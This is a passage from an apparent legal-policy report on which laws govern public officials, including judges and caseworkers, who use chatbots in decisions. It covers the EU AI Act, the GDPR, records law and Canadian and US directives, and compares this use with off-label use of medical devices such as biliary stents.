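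The other important date is 2 August 2030, the final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities. It is not a general postponement for the public sector, because a high-risk system that reaches the market after 2 December 2027 must comply from the start, even if a court buys it. For a system that was already on sale, the high-risk rules normally apply only after a significant change to its design. Article 111(2), however, requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by the 2030 deadline even without such a change. The original Act already contained that deadline, and the amending law kept it.

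These rules suit software that stays the same for years. Chatbot companies replace the models in their products several times a year, and a new model seems to be a significant design change, although neither law uses chatbots as an example. If a new model does count as one, a high-risk chatbot would lose its grace period within months of December 2027. Otherwise, the 2030 deadline would apply only to systems intended for public authorities, and a consumer chatbot's provider could deny that its product was one of them.

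## Which other laws apply to officials who use chatbots?

The AI Act's heaviest duties depend on what a provider says its chatbot is for. Older laws apply when an official makes a decision, discloses personal data or secrets, or creates a document, whichever tool the official used. Some apply even to a single question typed into a private account.

### Reasons and a fair hearing

In most legal systems, public bodies must let a person respond before making a decision that harms them, and must give reasons for it. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights puts both duties on EU institutions, and national authorities have similar ones. American agencies generally must give people notice and a chance to respond before cutting off their benefits, and courts can strike down arbitrary decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a government-wide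 rule, notes that the law requires more procedural fairness for decisions that matter more to the person affected.

A caseworker who refuses someone housing benefit has to explain the refusal, even if ChatGPT wrote the letter. This duty works well when the chatbot gets the facts wrong. If the letter lists wages the claimant never received, he can produce his payslips and win his appeal without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

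The duty to give reasons works less well when a chatbot's text is good. Much of the duty's value came from the effort of writing, which made officials check whether the facts supported the result. A chatbot can write adequate reasons for either a refusal or an award in seconds. An appeal body that reviews only the stated reasons, as Chubut's high court thinks it should, may find nothing wrong with either decision.

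The right to a hearing helps a claimant if the chatbot added a fact, such as the typical rent on his street, because he can object that he had no chance to dispute it. He cannot make that objection if the chatbot only weighed facts he had supplied. American courts also judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot substitute better ones during a lawsuit. This rule does not prevent an official from asking a chatbot for better reasons before signing the decision.

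### Personal data in a private account

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to almost any use of personal data by a public body, although police investigating crimes follow a separate directive. It covers even a single prompt containing a claimant's name and income. The office needs a legal basis for using the data and a contract with any company that handles the data on its behalf. An official's personal ChatGPT account comes with no such contract, so entering personal data there is probably the clearest breach in informal official use. Deleting the name may not help, since a rare illness and a small village can together identify someone.

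In a 2024 case about the German legal publisher juris, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation doesn't escape liability just because someone acting under its authority ignored its instructions, so an office can't simply blame the official.

The claimant may ask the office what data it holds on him and who has received it. An office that doesn't know about the private account will give him the wrong answer. If it finds out, it must normally report the breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours, and tell the claimant if the risk to him is high. Data protection authorities can't supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a judge's prompt is largely outside their supervision.

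Canada's federal government tells its staff, in *Generative AI in your daily work*, never to enter personal, protected or classified information into public tools and not to process client cases on them.

### When an automated result counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Such decisions are lawful only if the person has explicitly consented, they are necessary for a contract, or a law authorises them. An official who signs a chatbot's recommendation can argue that Article 22 does not apply because a human made the decision.

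A case about credit scores weakened that reply. SCHUFA, a German agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A woman who had been unable to get a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general outline. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that when a lender draws strongly on the score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. It also argued that if SCHUFA's score were only preparation, the woman would lose her right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision (Verfassungsblog, 2023). According to Bristows' *Who is making the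 (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

If caseworkers in a benefits office paste every claim into a chatbot and follow its recommendation 98 times out of 100, there is a good argument after SCHUFA that the recommendation itself counts as the decision. It would be odd to hold the chatbot company responsible, since it knows nothing about the claims, but the office would need a law that authorises automated refusals.

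The 98 percent agreement rate isn't conclusive, because a good chatbot and a careful caseworker would also agree on most easy claims. Evidence that the caseworkers had spent thirty seconds on each claim or had never opened the files would be stronger. An official who consults a chatbot once leaves no such pattern, so SCHUFA is unlikely to help the claimant in such a case.

Dutch guidance from July 2025 is more useful for a single case. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, a human assessor must consider all relevant factors, not just those the algorithm used. An official who read only the chatbot's summary would not meet that standard.

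The UK loosened its own version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which covers public bodies as well as companies. Duckmanton's *Automated Decision Making* describes the new approach as risk-based, with different practices for high-risk and low-risk situations. Under the Act, it still matters whether a person was meaningfully involved, so an official's signature alone should not be enough in the UK either.

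### Official secrets

Secrecy rules protect information even when it isn't about an individual, such as sealed bids or police plans. OPB reports that cities in Washington State redacted some of the ChatGPT histories they released. The redacted passages, which city employees had typed into ChatGPT, included computer code for tracking homeless encampments and details of an active police investigation.

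It is less clear whether typing a secret into a chatbot counts as disclosing it, because nobody at the company may ever read it. The safer view is that it does, since the text is now on an outside company's servers. But some offences also require a risk of harm. In Germany, for example, an official who reveals a secret without authority commits this kind of crime only if doing so endangers important public interests. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that if nobody had opened the file.

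A careful official can avoid the secrecy rules altogether by describing a case in general terms. The chatbot's answer may still decide the case.

### Are prompts public records?

Public records laws may require an agency to keep a prompt and to release it to someone who asks. In a memo, the US National Archives addressed whether federal agencies must keep prompts. *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reported on the memo in August.

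Under the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, whether chatbot text is a federal record depends on what the agency does with it. Prompts are likely to be records if someone saves them in an agency system and then circulates them or uses them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. An agency has not necessarily "received" an answer that is stored only on the servers of a service such as ChatGPT or Claude. Rough notes that nobody circulates or relies on in a decision are personal files. Even when a prompt is a record, the agency may be able to delete it after producing the next document.

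Justin Fox's spreadsheet of ChatGPT answers at the humanities endowment would easily meet this test, because he saved the answers and sent them to the acting chairman. The test is harder to apply to an official who asks the same question on her own phone and writes up the conclusion in her own words. She relied on the answer in a decision, which is a reason to treat it as a record, but the agency never captured it, which is a reason not to. Another federal rule requires employees to copy records from private messaging accounts to official ones within 20 days, but it defines messaging as communication between individuals, so it probably doesn't cover chatbot conversations.

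Some state laws cover more of what officials keep in private accounts. The supreme courts of Washington (2015) and California (2017) held that messages about public business on an employee's personal phone or account can be public records. The same reasoning should apply to a private ChatGPT history, but the agency would generally rely on the employee to search it.

Washington's State Archivist suggests that prompts could be public records, but according to *Navigating the Digital Tide*, a guide from the law firm Schwabe, they probably don't need to be kept on their own, much like browser history. Local rules can be stricter. MRSC, which advises Washington's local governments, quotes a city policy that requires staff to keep prompts and outputs or be able to retrieve them. In California, CSDA's *Public Records Act Meets AI* (2026) still treated whether agencies must keep prompts as an open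 question. An employee may therefore be free to delete a prompt that the city would have to release if someone requested it before it was deleted.

Canada's guidance tells staff to set tools not to save conversations. This protects clients' data, but it may also destroy the only evidence of what an official asked.

Public records laws can reveal much more about how officials use chatbots than single scandals do, if the logs survive. *GovChat*, a study based largely on public records requests, collected 3,216 chat threads from 15 state and local jurisdictions in five states. Policy analysis accounted for 20.2 percent of the threads and contracting for 15.8 percent. The study found errors in 19 percent of the legal citations the chatbots generated. The logs run from 2023 to 2026 and include older models, so this figure may overstate the error rate of current ones. The study also covers only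 the conversations that governments handed over.

### Rules about the decision in Canada and the United States

The Canadian directive covers any tool that a federal department uses to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that this includes partial automation, such as giving an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's information, even if the officer makes the final decision. One of the guide's examples is a "chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action". The directive doesn't cover drafting documents when this doesn't affect anyone's rights, so it may well cover drafting the reasons for a refusal.

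A senior official must publish an impact assessment before the tool goes into use, and the department must tell clients about the automation and explain the results. A human must make the final decision when the impact is high. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the tax agency or provincial governments.

The directive probably doesn't cover an officer's private ChatGPT account, because it applies to systems "developed or procured" after 1 April 2020, and a department that never bought ChatGPT has neither developed nor procured it. Arguably the directive could still apply, since under the guide a system is in production once it is in use and affects real clients. Even if the directive applies, the senior official can't assess a tool that nobody has mentioned.

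The US budget office's memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), starts with a wider scope. It covers AI "developed, used, or acquired by or on behalf of" executive agencies, so an employee's use of a private account for agency work plausibly counts. The strictest duties apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), lists uses that the budget office presumes to be high-impact, including decisions on benefits, federal jobs and asylum. Agencies must test such AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it and offer a human review or appeal where appropriate.

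Under the memo, the agency must state the AI's intended purpose in the impact assessment, based on its own use of the tool. The memo therefore covers an agency's use of AI in a benefits decision, whatever the vendor's terms say. It does not apply to courts.

### The official who reads, agrees and signs

*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, a later memo by Kupor (2026), addresses whether human review takes a tool out of the high-impact category. Kupor heads the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. In the agency's view, AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result, because the decision then has its own justification. Under the memo, agencies should treat the use as high-impact if officials approve the output without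 looking at the underlying record or restate the AI's rationale without verifying it.

This is the most precise test in these rules for an official who reads a chatbot's answer, agrees and signs. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objects that a tool can strongly affect an outcome and still avoid the safeguards. An official influenced by an AI summary that recommends rejecting a candidate may look in the application for evidence to support that recommendation and cite it. The file would then show an independent justification, even if the official would have hired the candidate without the summary.

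Canada's rules would cover a recommendation that an officer had carefully reviewed, but probably not one obtained through a private account. The American memo probably covers private accounts, but its strictest duties don't apply if the official carefully reviewed the answer.

Suppose the housing caseworker describes a claim to her own chatbot without any identifying details. It recommends refusal, its argument convinces her, and she signs a well-reasoned refusal letter. She has given the company no personal data or secrets, the claimant has seen every fact, and her agency has no copy of the chat. Article 22 doesn't apply if she considered the claim herself. It is hard to name a rule in any of these laws that she has broken, though she may have violated a workplace ban on chatbots.

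That may be acceptable. Officials often take advice from colleagues, and what persuaded them doesn't matter legally as long as they decide for themselves. But a colleague advises one office, while thousands of caseworkers may get the same doubtful reading of a rule from the same chatbot, and no claimant would see more than one of the resulting letters.

### Who can enforce these rules

| Rule | Who can enforce it | What the affected person needs to know |
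|---|---|---|
| Reasons and hearing | The person, through an appeal or a court | The stated reasons, plus any facts the office did not disclose |
| GDPR, entering data | Data protection authority; the person, in court | That an official typed in their data |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authority; the person, in court | How far the official relied on the output |
| Official secrecy | Employer or prosecutor | Usually no claim of their own |
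| Public records | Archives for keeping; the requester, in court, for release | That a record may exist |
| Canada's directive | Treasury Board | That the department used an automated system |
| M-25-21 | The agency's chief AI officer and the budget office | Creates no rights for the public |

Only the first rule works for someone who has no idea that an official used a chatbot. For most of the others, the official may be the only person who knows the necessary facts. A claimant in the EU can partly get around this by asking the office specifically whether anyone entered his data into an AI service. That gives the office a reason to ask the caseworker, though it still has to rely on her answer.

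## How does the law handle off-label use of medical devices?

*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the AI Act's reliance on intended purpose to EU product safety law. Medical device law also relies on intended purpose, and professionals have been departing from the stated purpose of devices for decades. The law regulates the maker according to the stated use but leaves doctors largely free to use the device for something else, relying on other controls, such as licensing and malpractice suits, to keep them careful. Some off-label uses turned out well and others did harm, and the controls were weakest once a use had become common.

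### How US regulators decide what a device is for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews riskier devices before they go on sale. The riskiest need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials. Most of the others need only clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Clearance is much cheaper, so a maker has good reason to present a new device as a variation on an old one.

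When the FDA reviews a device for clearance, it normally takes the intended use from the labels, instructions and advertising that the maker submits. After the device goes on sale, the FDA can consider much more. Under the federal regulation, eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a device's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent can include sales talk, the device's design and the way the company distributes it. If a company labels a stent for bile ducts but sends its sales staff to talk to vascular surgeons about leg arteries, the FDA can conclude that the company intends the stent for leg arteries.

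However, a company doesn't intend an unapproved use merely because it knows that doctors are using its device that way. The FDA added this limit in 2021. Without it, a popular off-label use could put a company in breach of the law even if the company had done nothing to encourage it.

The FDA's *Determination of Intended Use for 510(k) Devices* (2002) also sets out a procedure for cases where a use outside the proposed label is reasonably likely and could cause harm. A senior official consults the maker, who may change the design to address the problem. Otherwise, the FDA clears the device on condition that its label warns against the use. The maker can't alter the warning without a new application, but doctors remain free to disregard it.

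### The doctor's freedom

Since 1997, the federal statute *Practice of medicine* (U.S. Code, 2024) has protected health care practitioners' authority to use "any legally marketed device" for any condition or disease, provided they have a legitimate professional relationship with the patient. The statute leaves the ban on promoting unapproved uses in place, so a manufacturer can be barred from advertising a use that a surgeon may lawfully perform.

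This division follows partly from the American constitution, under which the states regulate medical practice. Health Law Advisor's *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers* describes the 1997 statute as reflecting that limit on federal power. The division also has a medical reason, because clinical trials test a product on a defined group of patients, and a doctor may need to treat someone who is younger or sicker, has a rarer disease, or has tried every approved treatment without success.

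The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, struck down an FDA ban on using electrical stimulation devices to treat aggressive or self-injurious behaviour. The FDA had found that this use posed an unreasonable risk of injury, but it had not banned the devices for other uses. A residential centre that used the devices challenged the ban, together with parents and guardians of its patients. The court held that banning one use of a device regulates the practice of medicine, which the 1997 statute forbids the FDA to do.

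The result was odd, since the FDA could ban a device entirely but could not ban only its most dangerous use. In December 2022, Congress changed the law to let the agency ban a device for particular uses. Doctors' freedom to use devices off-label is therefore a policy choice that lawmakers can narrow when they are worried enough about one use.

### What the maker may tell doctors

Banning companies from any discussion of unapproved uses would keep useful studies from doctors, but letting them promote those uses freely would remove their reason to pay for trials. The FDA tries to address both problems in its January 2025 guidance, *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information*.

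Under this guidance, a company may send doctors journal articles, clinical guidelines or textbook chapters about an unapproved use of its product. The studies must be scientifically sound. The company has to state that the FDA has not approved the use, include the current labelling, describe serious risks, and disclose any authors it paid. It should keep this material apart from its advertising. At a medical conference, for example, the FDA strongly recommends a separate area of the company's booth. On a website, the material should be on its own page, with no direct link from promotional pages.

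If a company follows these recommendations, the FDA assures it that the agency won't treat the communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use. The recommendations are not binding, and the FDA published them marked "not for current implementation" pending the White House budget office's decision on their paperwork requirements.

The separation seems sensible for a printed brochure, but a doctor can read both pages in the same afternoon and hear from the same company on both subjects. The FDA has said it worries that doctors will confuse proven uses with unproven ones. Its disclosure rules probably reduce that confusion without removing it.

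Free-speech law also limits what the FDA can forbid. RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, describes two cases about drugs in which courts protected companies or their staff. In one, the drug company Amarin defeated the FDA and won the right to make truthful, non-misleading statements about an off-label use. The ban on promotion is therefore easier to enforce against false claims than against true statements about weak evidence.

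### When a general tool needs a new review

Some devices, such as scalpels and ultrasound machines, have a general purpose that isn't tied to one disease. The FDA therefore has to decide when a general clearance allows a maker to advertise a specific use. Its main answer is *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998).

The FDA ranks claims by how specific they are. For a treatment device, the ranking runs from a function, such as cutting, to a type of tissue, an organ, a disease and finally an effect on patients' health. A more specific claim needs only another clearance if it falls within the general use, but it normally requires full premarket approval if it amounts to a new intended use.

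| General use already cleared | Specific claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound images of soft tissue | Showing small parts such as tendons and nerves | Within the general use |
| Ultrasound images of soft tissue | Helping to tell benign from malignant breast lesions | New intended use |
| Laser for skin resurfacing | Removing wrinkles | Within the general use |
| Laser for cutting and coagulating soft tissue | Reshaping the eye to correct short sight | New intended use |
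| Radio-frequency device for destroying soft tissue in urology | Treating prostate cancer | New intended use |
| Test that measures a clotting factor in patients who may lack it | Predicting strokes in adults without symptoms | New intended use |

The two ultrasound claims could involve the same machine performing the same function, but doctors use the results to make different decisions. A doctor can usually see when an image of a tendon is poor, but a falsely reassuring image of a breast lesion can postpone a biopsy while a cancer grows.

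The FDA weighs seven factors, without scores or a fixed threshold:

- whether the specific use brings new risks
- how much it affects public health
- whether a body of evidence already supports it
- whether the measures of success for the general use still apply
- whether the device is a tool or is itself the treatment
- whether it needs another product to work safely
- whether design changes make it less suitable for its other uses

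Liposuction illustrates the tool-or-treatment factor. Surgeons already used suction machines to clear tissue and fluid during operations. When manufacturers wanted to sell them for removing body fat, the FDA required full approval because suction had become the purpose of the operation. Many of the patients would also be healthy, and no controlled trials had tested the outcome.

The factors can also favour the maker. The FDA let condom makers claim protection against HIV based on an older, general claim about sexually transmitted disease. It had limited data on effectiveness, but condoms block HIV in the same way as other infections, had a good safety record, and offered a very large potential benefit. The FDA says it clears the vast majority of specific claims of this kind.

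The FDA declined to write a firm rule because it wanted reviewers to keep their discretion, so companies can't always predict what it will decide. The doctrine also applies only to what the maker claims. A radiologist could use an ordinary ultrasound machine to examine a breast lesion the day after the FDA refused to clear the maker's claim for that use, and the 1997 statute would protect the radiologist's decision.

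### The European version

The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines intended purpose much as the AI Act does, but also takes into account the maker's clinical evaluation. It does not generally govern what doctors may do with a device, so off-label treatment is mainly a matter for national medical law.

The leading case on the maker's role concerned ActiveTwo, a system made by the Dutch company BioSemi that records electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it to study cognition. Brain Products, a German competitor, argued that it needed certification as a medical device. Covington's *CJEU Clarifies Medical Device Borderline* (2012) reports that the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, because the maker did not intend the system for a medical purpose. A system that took the same measurements but was sold for diagnosis would have fallen under the device rules.

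The Court applied this reasoning to software in 2017. A program that warns doctors about drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device if its maker intends it for that purpose. According to Taylor Wessing (2018), the Court repeated that use in a medical setting isn't enough to make software a medical device.

Hospital Pharmacy Europe pointed out an obvious loophole in *Brain Products* for products that are plainly useful only for medicine but that their makers avoid describing that way. The Court returned to the definition of a medical device on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach*, a German dispute over blank wristbands that hospitals print to identify patients. According to Osborne Clarke, the Court held that the maker's stated purpose is only one element of the definition. The product must also objectively perform one of the medical functions listed in the regulation, according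 to Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device* (2026).

The second condition stops a company from turning an ordinary product into a medical device by describing it as one. This doesn't clearly close the loophole, because a product may still fail the first condition if its maker avoids any medical claim. The law firm Sidley considers the judgment useful guidance for borderline software, including AI-enabled tools, so the judgment could also matter if a company argues that its health chatbot is not a device.

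Under Article 16 of the regulation, anyone other than the maker who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the maker's obligations. An older EU directive on diagnostic tests, which Bird & Bird's *Parallel importation of In Vitro diagnostic medical devices* quotes, had a narrower rule. It covered people who assigned a purpose to a product in order to market it under their own name, which clearly excluded a doctor treating a patient. Article 16 has no wording about marketing under one's own name in its rule on changes of purpose.

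The better reading of Article 16 of the EU Medical Device Regulation is that a doctor who uses a device off-label does not become its manufacturer, although the literal wording might suggest otherwise. Using a product differently doesn't change its stated purpose, and the same reasoning applies to a judge under Article 25 of the AI Act. A hospital that relabelled a device and supplied it to others for a new use would be much more likely to count as a manufacturer.

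### Bile-duct stents in leg arteries

A stent is a small tube that holds a channel in the body open. Metal bile-duct stents relieve blockages caused by cancer, usually in patients whom doctors can't cure. Doctors also began putting these stents into leg arteries narrowed by plaque. These patients were often in pain, and severe cases can end in amputation.

A stent cleared for bile ducts faces different demands in a leg artery, where it may have to last for years and bend with a joint. FDA's *Metal Expandable Biliary Stents* (2019) lists the resulting dangers, including fracture, metal fatigue and renewed narrowing of the artery, which makers don't test for when they seek clearance for bile ducts. Since 1998 the FDA has required warnings on these stents because it considered their use in blood vessels likely and potentially harmful.

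The warnings did not stop the practice. *Study looks at off-label use of biliary stents* (Medical Xpress, 2008) reports that Jonathan Bridges and William Maisel estimated that off-label implants for diseased leg arteries and similar vessels rose from 227,145 in 2003 to 275,795 in 2006, totaling about a million over the four years. In reports to the FDA from the same period, off-label use accounted for 81.2 percent of 1,036 confirmed malfunctions and 87.9 percent of 561 adverse events, and 13 patients died.

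The figures show that doctors treated about a million people off-label while, as Maisel noted, little evidence existed on whether the treatment worked. The percentages don't show that the stents were more dangerous in arteries than in bile ducts, because if nearly all the stents went into arteries, nearly all the problems would occur there too. The reported events amount to about one for every 2,000 off-label patients, which is reassuring only if doctors reported most problems, and they probably didn't.

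Doctors were partly right about using metal stents in blood vessels. The FDA later approved some for specific uses there after makers submitted evidence, but it still objects to the use of bile-duct stents that lack such approval. Results for drug-coated heart stents in leg arteries are uneven. According to *Biodegradable Stents in the Treatment of Arterial Stenosis*, they have succeeded below the knee only in narrowings shorter than 40 millimetres.

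### Screws in the spine

Pedicle screws fix metal rods or plates to the vertebrae so that the bones can fuse. In the 1980s the FDA refused to clear AcroMed's system of plates and screws for the spine. The company then obtained clearance to sell them for the long bones of the arms and legs, and surgeons used them in the spine anyway. Thousands of patients sued, and AcroMed agreed to a $100 million settlement. The US Supreme Court considered a related part of the litigation in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) and called off-label use an "accepted and necessary corollary" of a system that regulates devices without directing medical practice.

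By then, the FDA had largely accepted the surgeons' view, which is the closest any of the device cases comes to vindicating off-label use. In 1998 it moved pedicle screws into a less restrictive category for several spinal conditions, and it did the same for most remaining uses at the end of 2016.

*Degenerative Lumbar Spondylolisthesis with Spinal Stenosis* (Fischgrund et al., 1997) followed 67 patients with a slipped vertebra for two years. The bones fused in 82 percent of those who had screws and 45 percent of those who did not. But 76 percent of the patients with screws had good or excellent results, against 85 percent of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. The screws clearly helped the bones fuse, but patients who had them were no better off after two years, which a surgeon looking at X-rays could easily have missed.

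### Drug-coated stents in the heart

The first heart stents coated with a drug to keep scar tissue from blocking the artery again reached the US market in 2003 and 2004. Makers had tested them mainly on short, newly discovered narrowings, but cardiologists soon used them in longer ones, in branching arteries and in patients having a heart attack.

*Clinical Outcomes and Stent Thrombosis Following Off-label Use of Drug-Eluting Stents* (Win et al., 2007) found off-label use in 54.7 percent of 3,323 patients. Within a year, 17.5 percent of the off-label group had died, had a heart attack or needed another procedure on the same artery, compared with 8.9 percent of the others. But the off-label patients had worse disease to begin with, so they would probably have done worse with any treatment.

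In *A Comparison of Bare-Metal and Drug-Eluting Stents for Off-Label Indications*, Marroquin and colleagues (2008) compared off-label patients who received coated stents with those who received plain metal ones. After a year, and after adjustment for differences between the groups, the coated stents carried no greater risk of death or heart attack, and fewer patients who received them needed a repeat procedure. The study was not a randomised trial, but its comparison was more useful because it addressed the choice cardiologists faced. The FDA later approved coated stents for some of these uses, including treatment during a heart attack.

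### The better evidence on drugs

Researchers have measured off-label use more thoroughly for drugs than for devices, because prescriptions leave better records. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006) that 21 percent of US use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and judged that 73 percent of that off-label use had little or no scientific support.

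Eguale and colleagues (2016), in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population*, followed 46,021 adults in Quebec whose doctors recorded the reason for each new prescription. Patients had 19.7 harmful reactions per 10,000 months of off-label treatment and 12.5 per 10,000 months of on-label treatment. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk was 44 percent higher for off-label use.

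Off-label prescriptions without strong scientific evidence had a 54 percent higher risk of harmful reactions than on-label ones. Those with strong evidence were about as safe as on-label prescriptions. Official approval was therefore a useful sign of safety mainly because it tends to come with evidence. The study was observational, so sicker patients may account for part of the difference. It also did not test whether the drugs helped.

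Medical opinion is a poor substitute for evidence. Doctors once widely believed that suppressing minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would save lives. According to the FDA's 2025 guidance, a controlled trial by the US National Institutes of Health found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were about two and a half times as likely to die.

### What controls off-label use, and where it failed

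State boards license doctors and can suspend those who practise dangerously. They mostly respond to complaints and compare a doctor's conduct with accepted practice. That can stop a reckless individual, but it is less likely to stop an off-label use that is common among doctors, as when many vascular specialists were putting bile-duct stents in leg arteries in 2005.

Malpractice suits are also a weak check on off-label use. A patient has to prove that the doctor fell below the professional standard of care and that this caused the injury, and off-label use alone normally proves neither. Patients may not know that the use was off-label. In *Klein v. Biscup* (1996), a case about pedicle screws, an Ohio appeals court held that the surgeon had no duty to tell the patient about the device's regulatory status.

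Suits against makers are hard to win too. HarrisMartin's *11th Cir. Upholds Verdict Issued in Favor of Cook* (2016) reports a suit by a man whose mother had received a bile-duct stent off-label. The jury found for the maker, and the appeals court agreed that the plaintiff could not introduce a warning label that came after the procedure. The pedicle-screw settlement shows that litigation can be expensive for a company, but it came years after surgeons had adopted the screws.

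Insurers can refuse to pay for off-label use. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, covers only treatment that is "reasonable and necessary". Yeary (2016) describes a whistleblower's argument that an off-label device can't meet this test because the FDA has never found that use safe and effective. The whistleblower, a former salesman, accused Abbott of causing hospitals to bill Medicare for bile-duct stents used in blood vessels. Abbott replied that Medicare knew these stents were the standard of care for arteries, according to Medtech Insight's *Abbott Wins Off-Label Stent Marketing Suit*. The jury sided with Abbott, and the salesman lost his appeal (*United States v. Abbott Laboratories*, 2017, on Justia).

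Abbott's defence shows a problem that the insurer shares with licensing boards and malpractice courts, which is that they all look to what doctors generally do. Each of them resists a new off-label use to some extent, but once enough doctors adopt it, all these controls weaken together, whether or not anyone has tested the use.

Hospital committees choose which products to stock and which procedures each doctor may perform. They can spot a problem by comparing a hospital's orders for bile-duct stents with its number of bile-duct patients. But they usually grant permission by procedure, so a surgeon who may already place stents in leg arteries doesn't necessarily need new permission to use a different stent. Ethics boards review research, which doesn't include ordinary off-label treatment. Doctors at American hospitals implanted more than 200,000 bile-duct stents off-label each year, despite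 any checks the hospitals had.

Adverse-event reports worked better, though slowly. Makers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices, while individual doctors report voluntarily. In 2004 Johnson & Johnson's Cordis unit had 16 reports of injuries or malfunctions from the use of its bile-duct stent in blood vessels. Medtech Insight's *J&J biliary stent recall* (2004) reports that nine patients were injured, with effects including coma and seizure, and that Cordis revised its instructions.

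Off-label use of biliary stents kept growing for at least two more years. In October 2006 the FDA feared that it was out of control, according to Medtech Insight's *FDA Official Scolds Industry For Supporting Off-Label Use Of Biliary Stents*, and the agency put more pressure on manufacturers between 2006 and 2008. Off-label use accounted for about 90 percent of the FDA's reports on these stents in 2001–2006 and less than 40 percent a decade later. That fits a real decline in off-label use, though the arrival of approved stents for arteries probably helped too. Reporting thus helped correct the practice about ten years after the FDA first required warnings.

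The FDA can also order follow-up studies of certain devices, either as a condition of approval or later. A study of the approved use may provide little evidence about an unapproved one. Marroquin and colleagues' evidence on coated heart stents came from a registry funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, not from an FDA-ordered study.

Orders can also come too late to prevent harm. Gynaecologists began using hernia mesh to repair prolapsed pelvic organs without specific approval, and in 2002 the FDA cleared a mesh for vaginal repair of prolapse as equivalent to earlier products. After many reports of pain and of mesh wearing through tissue, the FDA ordered makers in 2012 to run safety studies. Most stopped selling the products instead. In 2019 the FDA ordered the last two makers to stop selling theirs because they had not shown that the benefits outweighed the risks.

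Off-label use can prevent the studies that would show whether it works. Medtech Insight reported an FDA official's complaint that off-label use of bile-duct stents in the main artery of the thigh was hindering the development of stents for that artery. Patients and doctors had less reason to accept a randomised trial when the hospital already had a stent they could use.

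## What carries over from medical devices to chatbots in public office?

A judge who drafts a ruling with ChatGPT is much like a surgeon who puts a bile-duct stent in a leg artery. In both cases, the product is lawful, its maker has not validated it for that use, and a professional chooses it anyway and is responsible for the result. The maker may also earn money from a use that it disclaims on the stent's label or in the chatbot's terms of service.

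Medicine has not settled who should be accountable for software that generates text. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible, on the grounds that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. Judges understand how a model works no better than doctors do, but a judge who made the same argument would be admitting to signing reasons they couldn't check.

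### Where the comparison fails

Calling a judge's use of ChatGPT "off-label" makes it sound more respectable than it is, because off-label use starts from an approved use. Makers of bile-duct stents had satisfied the FDA about their use in bile ducts, so a vascular surgeon could at least ask what would be different in a leg. A general chatbot has no approved use, so a judge has no tested case to reason from. Experiments like Posner and Saran's fill a little of this gap, one legal problem at a time.

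Doctors also tend to have a better reason to use a product outside its intended purpose, since approved treatments may already have failed their patient, whereas a judge can always read the file. The chatbot mostly saves time. That matters to litigants who have waited a year for a ruling, but it is a weaker reason for leaving its use to the professional's discretion.

A patient who is told that a treatment is off-label can refuse it or see another doctor, but a tenant in court can't choose another judge. If she learns that the judge is using a chatbot in time to object, the same judge will normally rule on her objection.

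An injured patient can sue the doctor, but American law gives judges absolute immunity from damages claims over their judicial acts, and English law gives them similar protection. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice directly may be able to sue its maker. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) covers one such lawsuit, which alleges that the advice broke California law. The tenant never used the chatbot, so her claim would be harder to make. An appeal can correct the ruling, but it carries no penalty for the judge. Losing the right to sue the decision-maker matters less than it seems, though, because malpractice suits did little to restrain the off-label use of stents.

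The lack of feedback is a bigger problem. A fractured stent shows up on a scan, and hospitals and makers have to report serious injuries. A judge may never find out that a chatbot's summary left out an email about damp, and no comparable system collects reports of such errors from officials.

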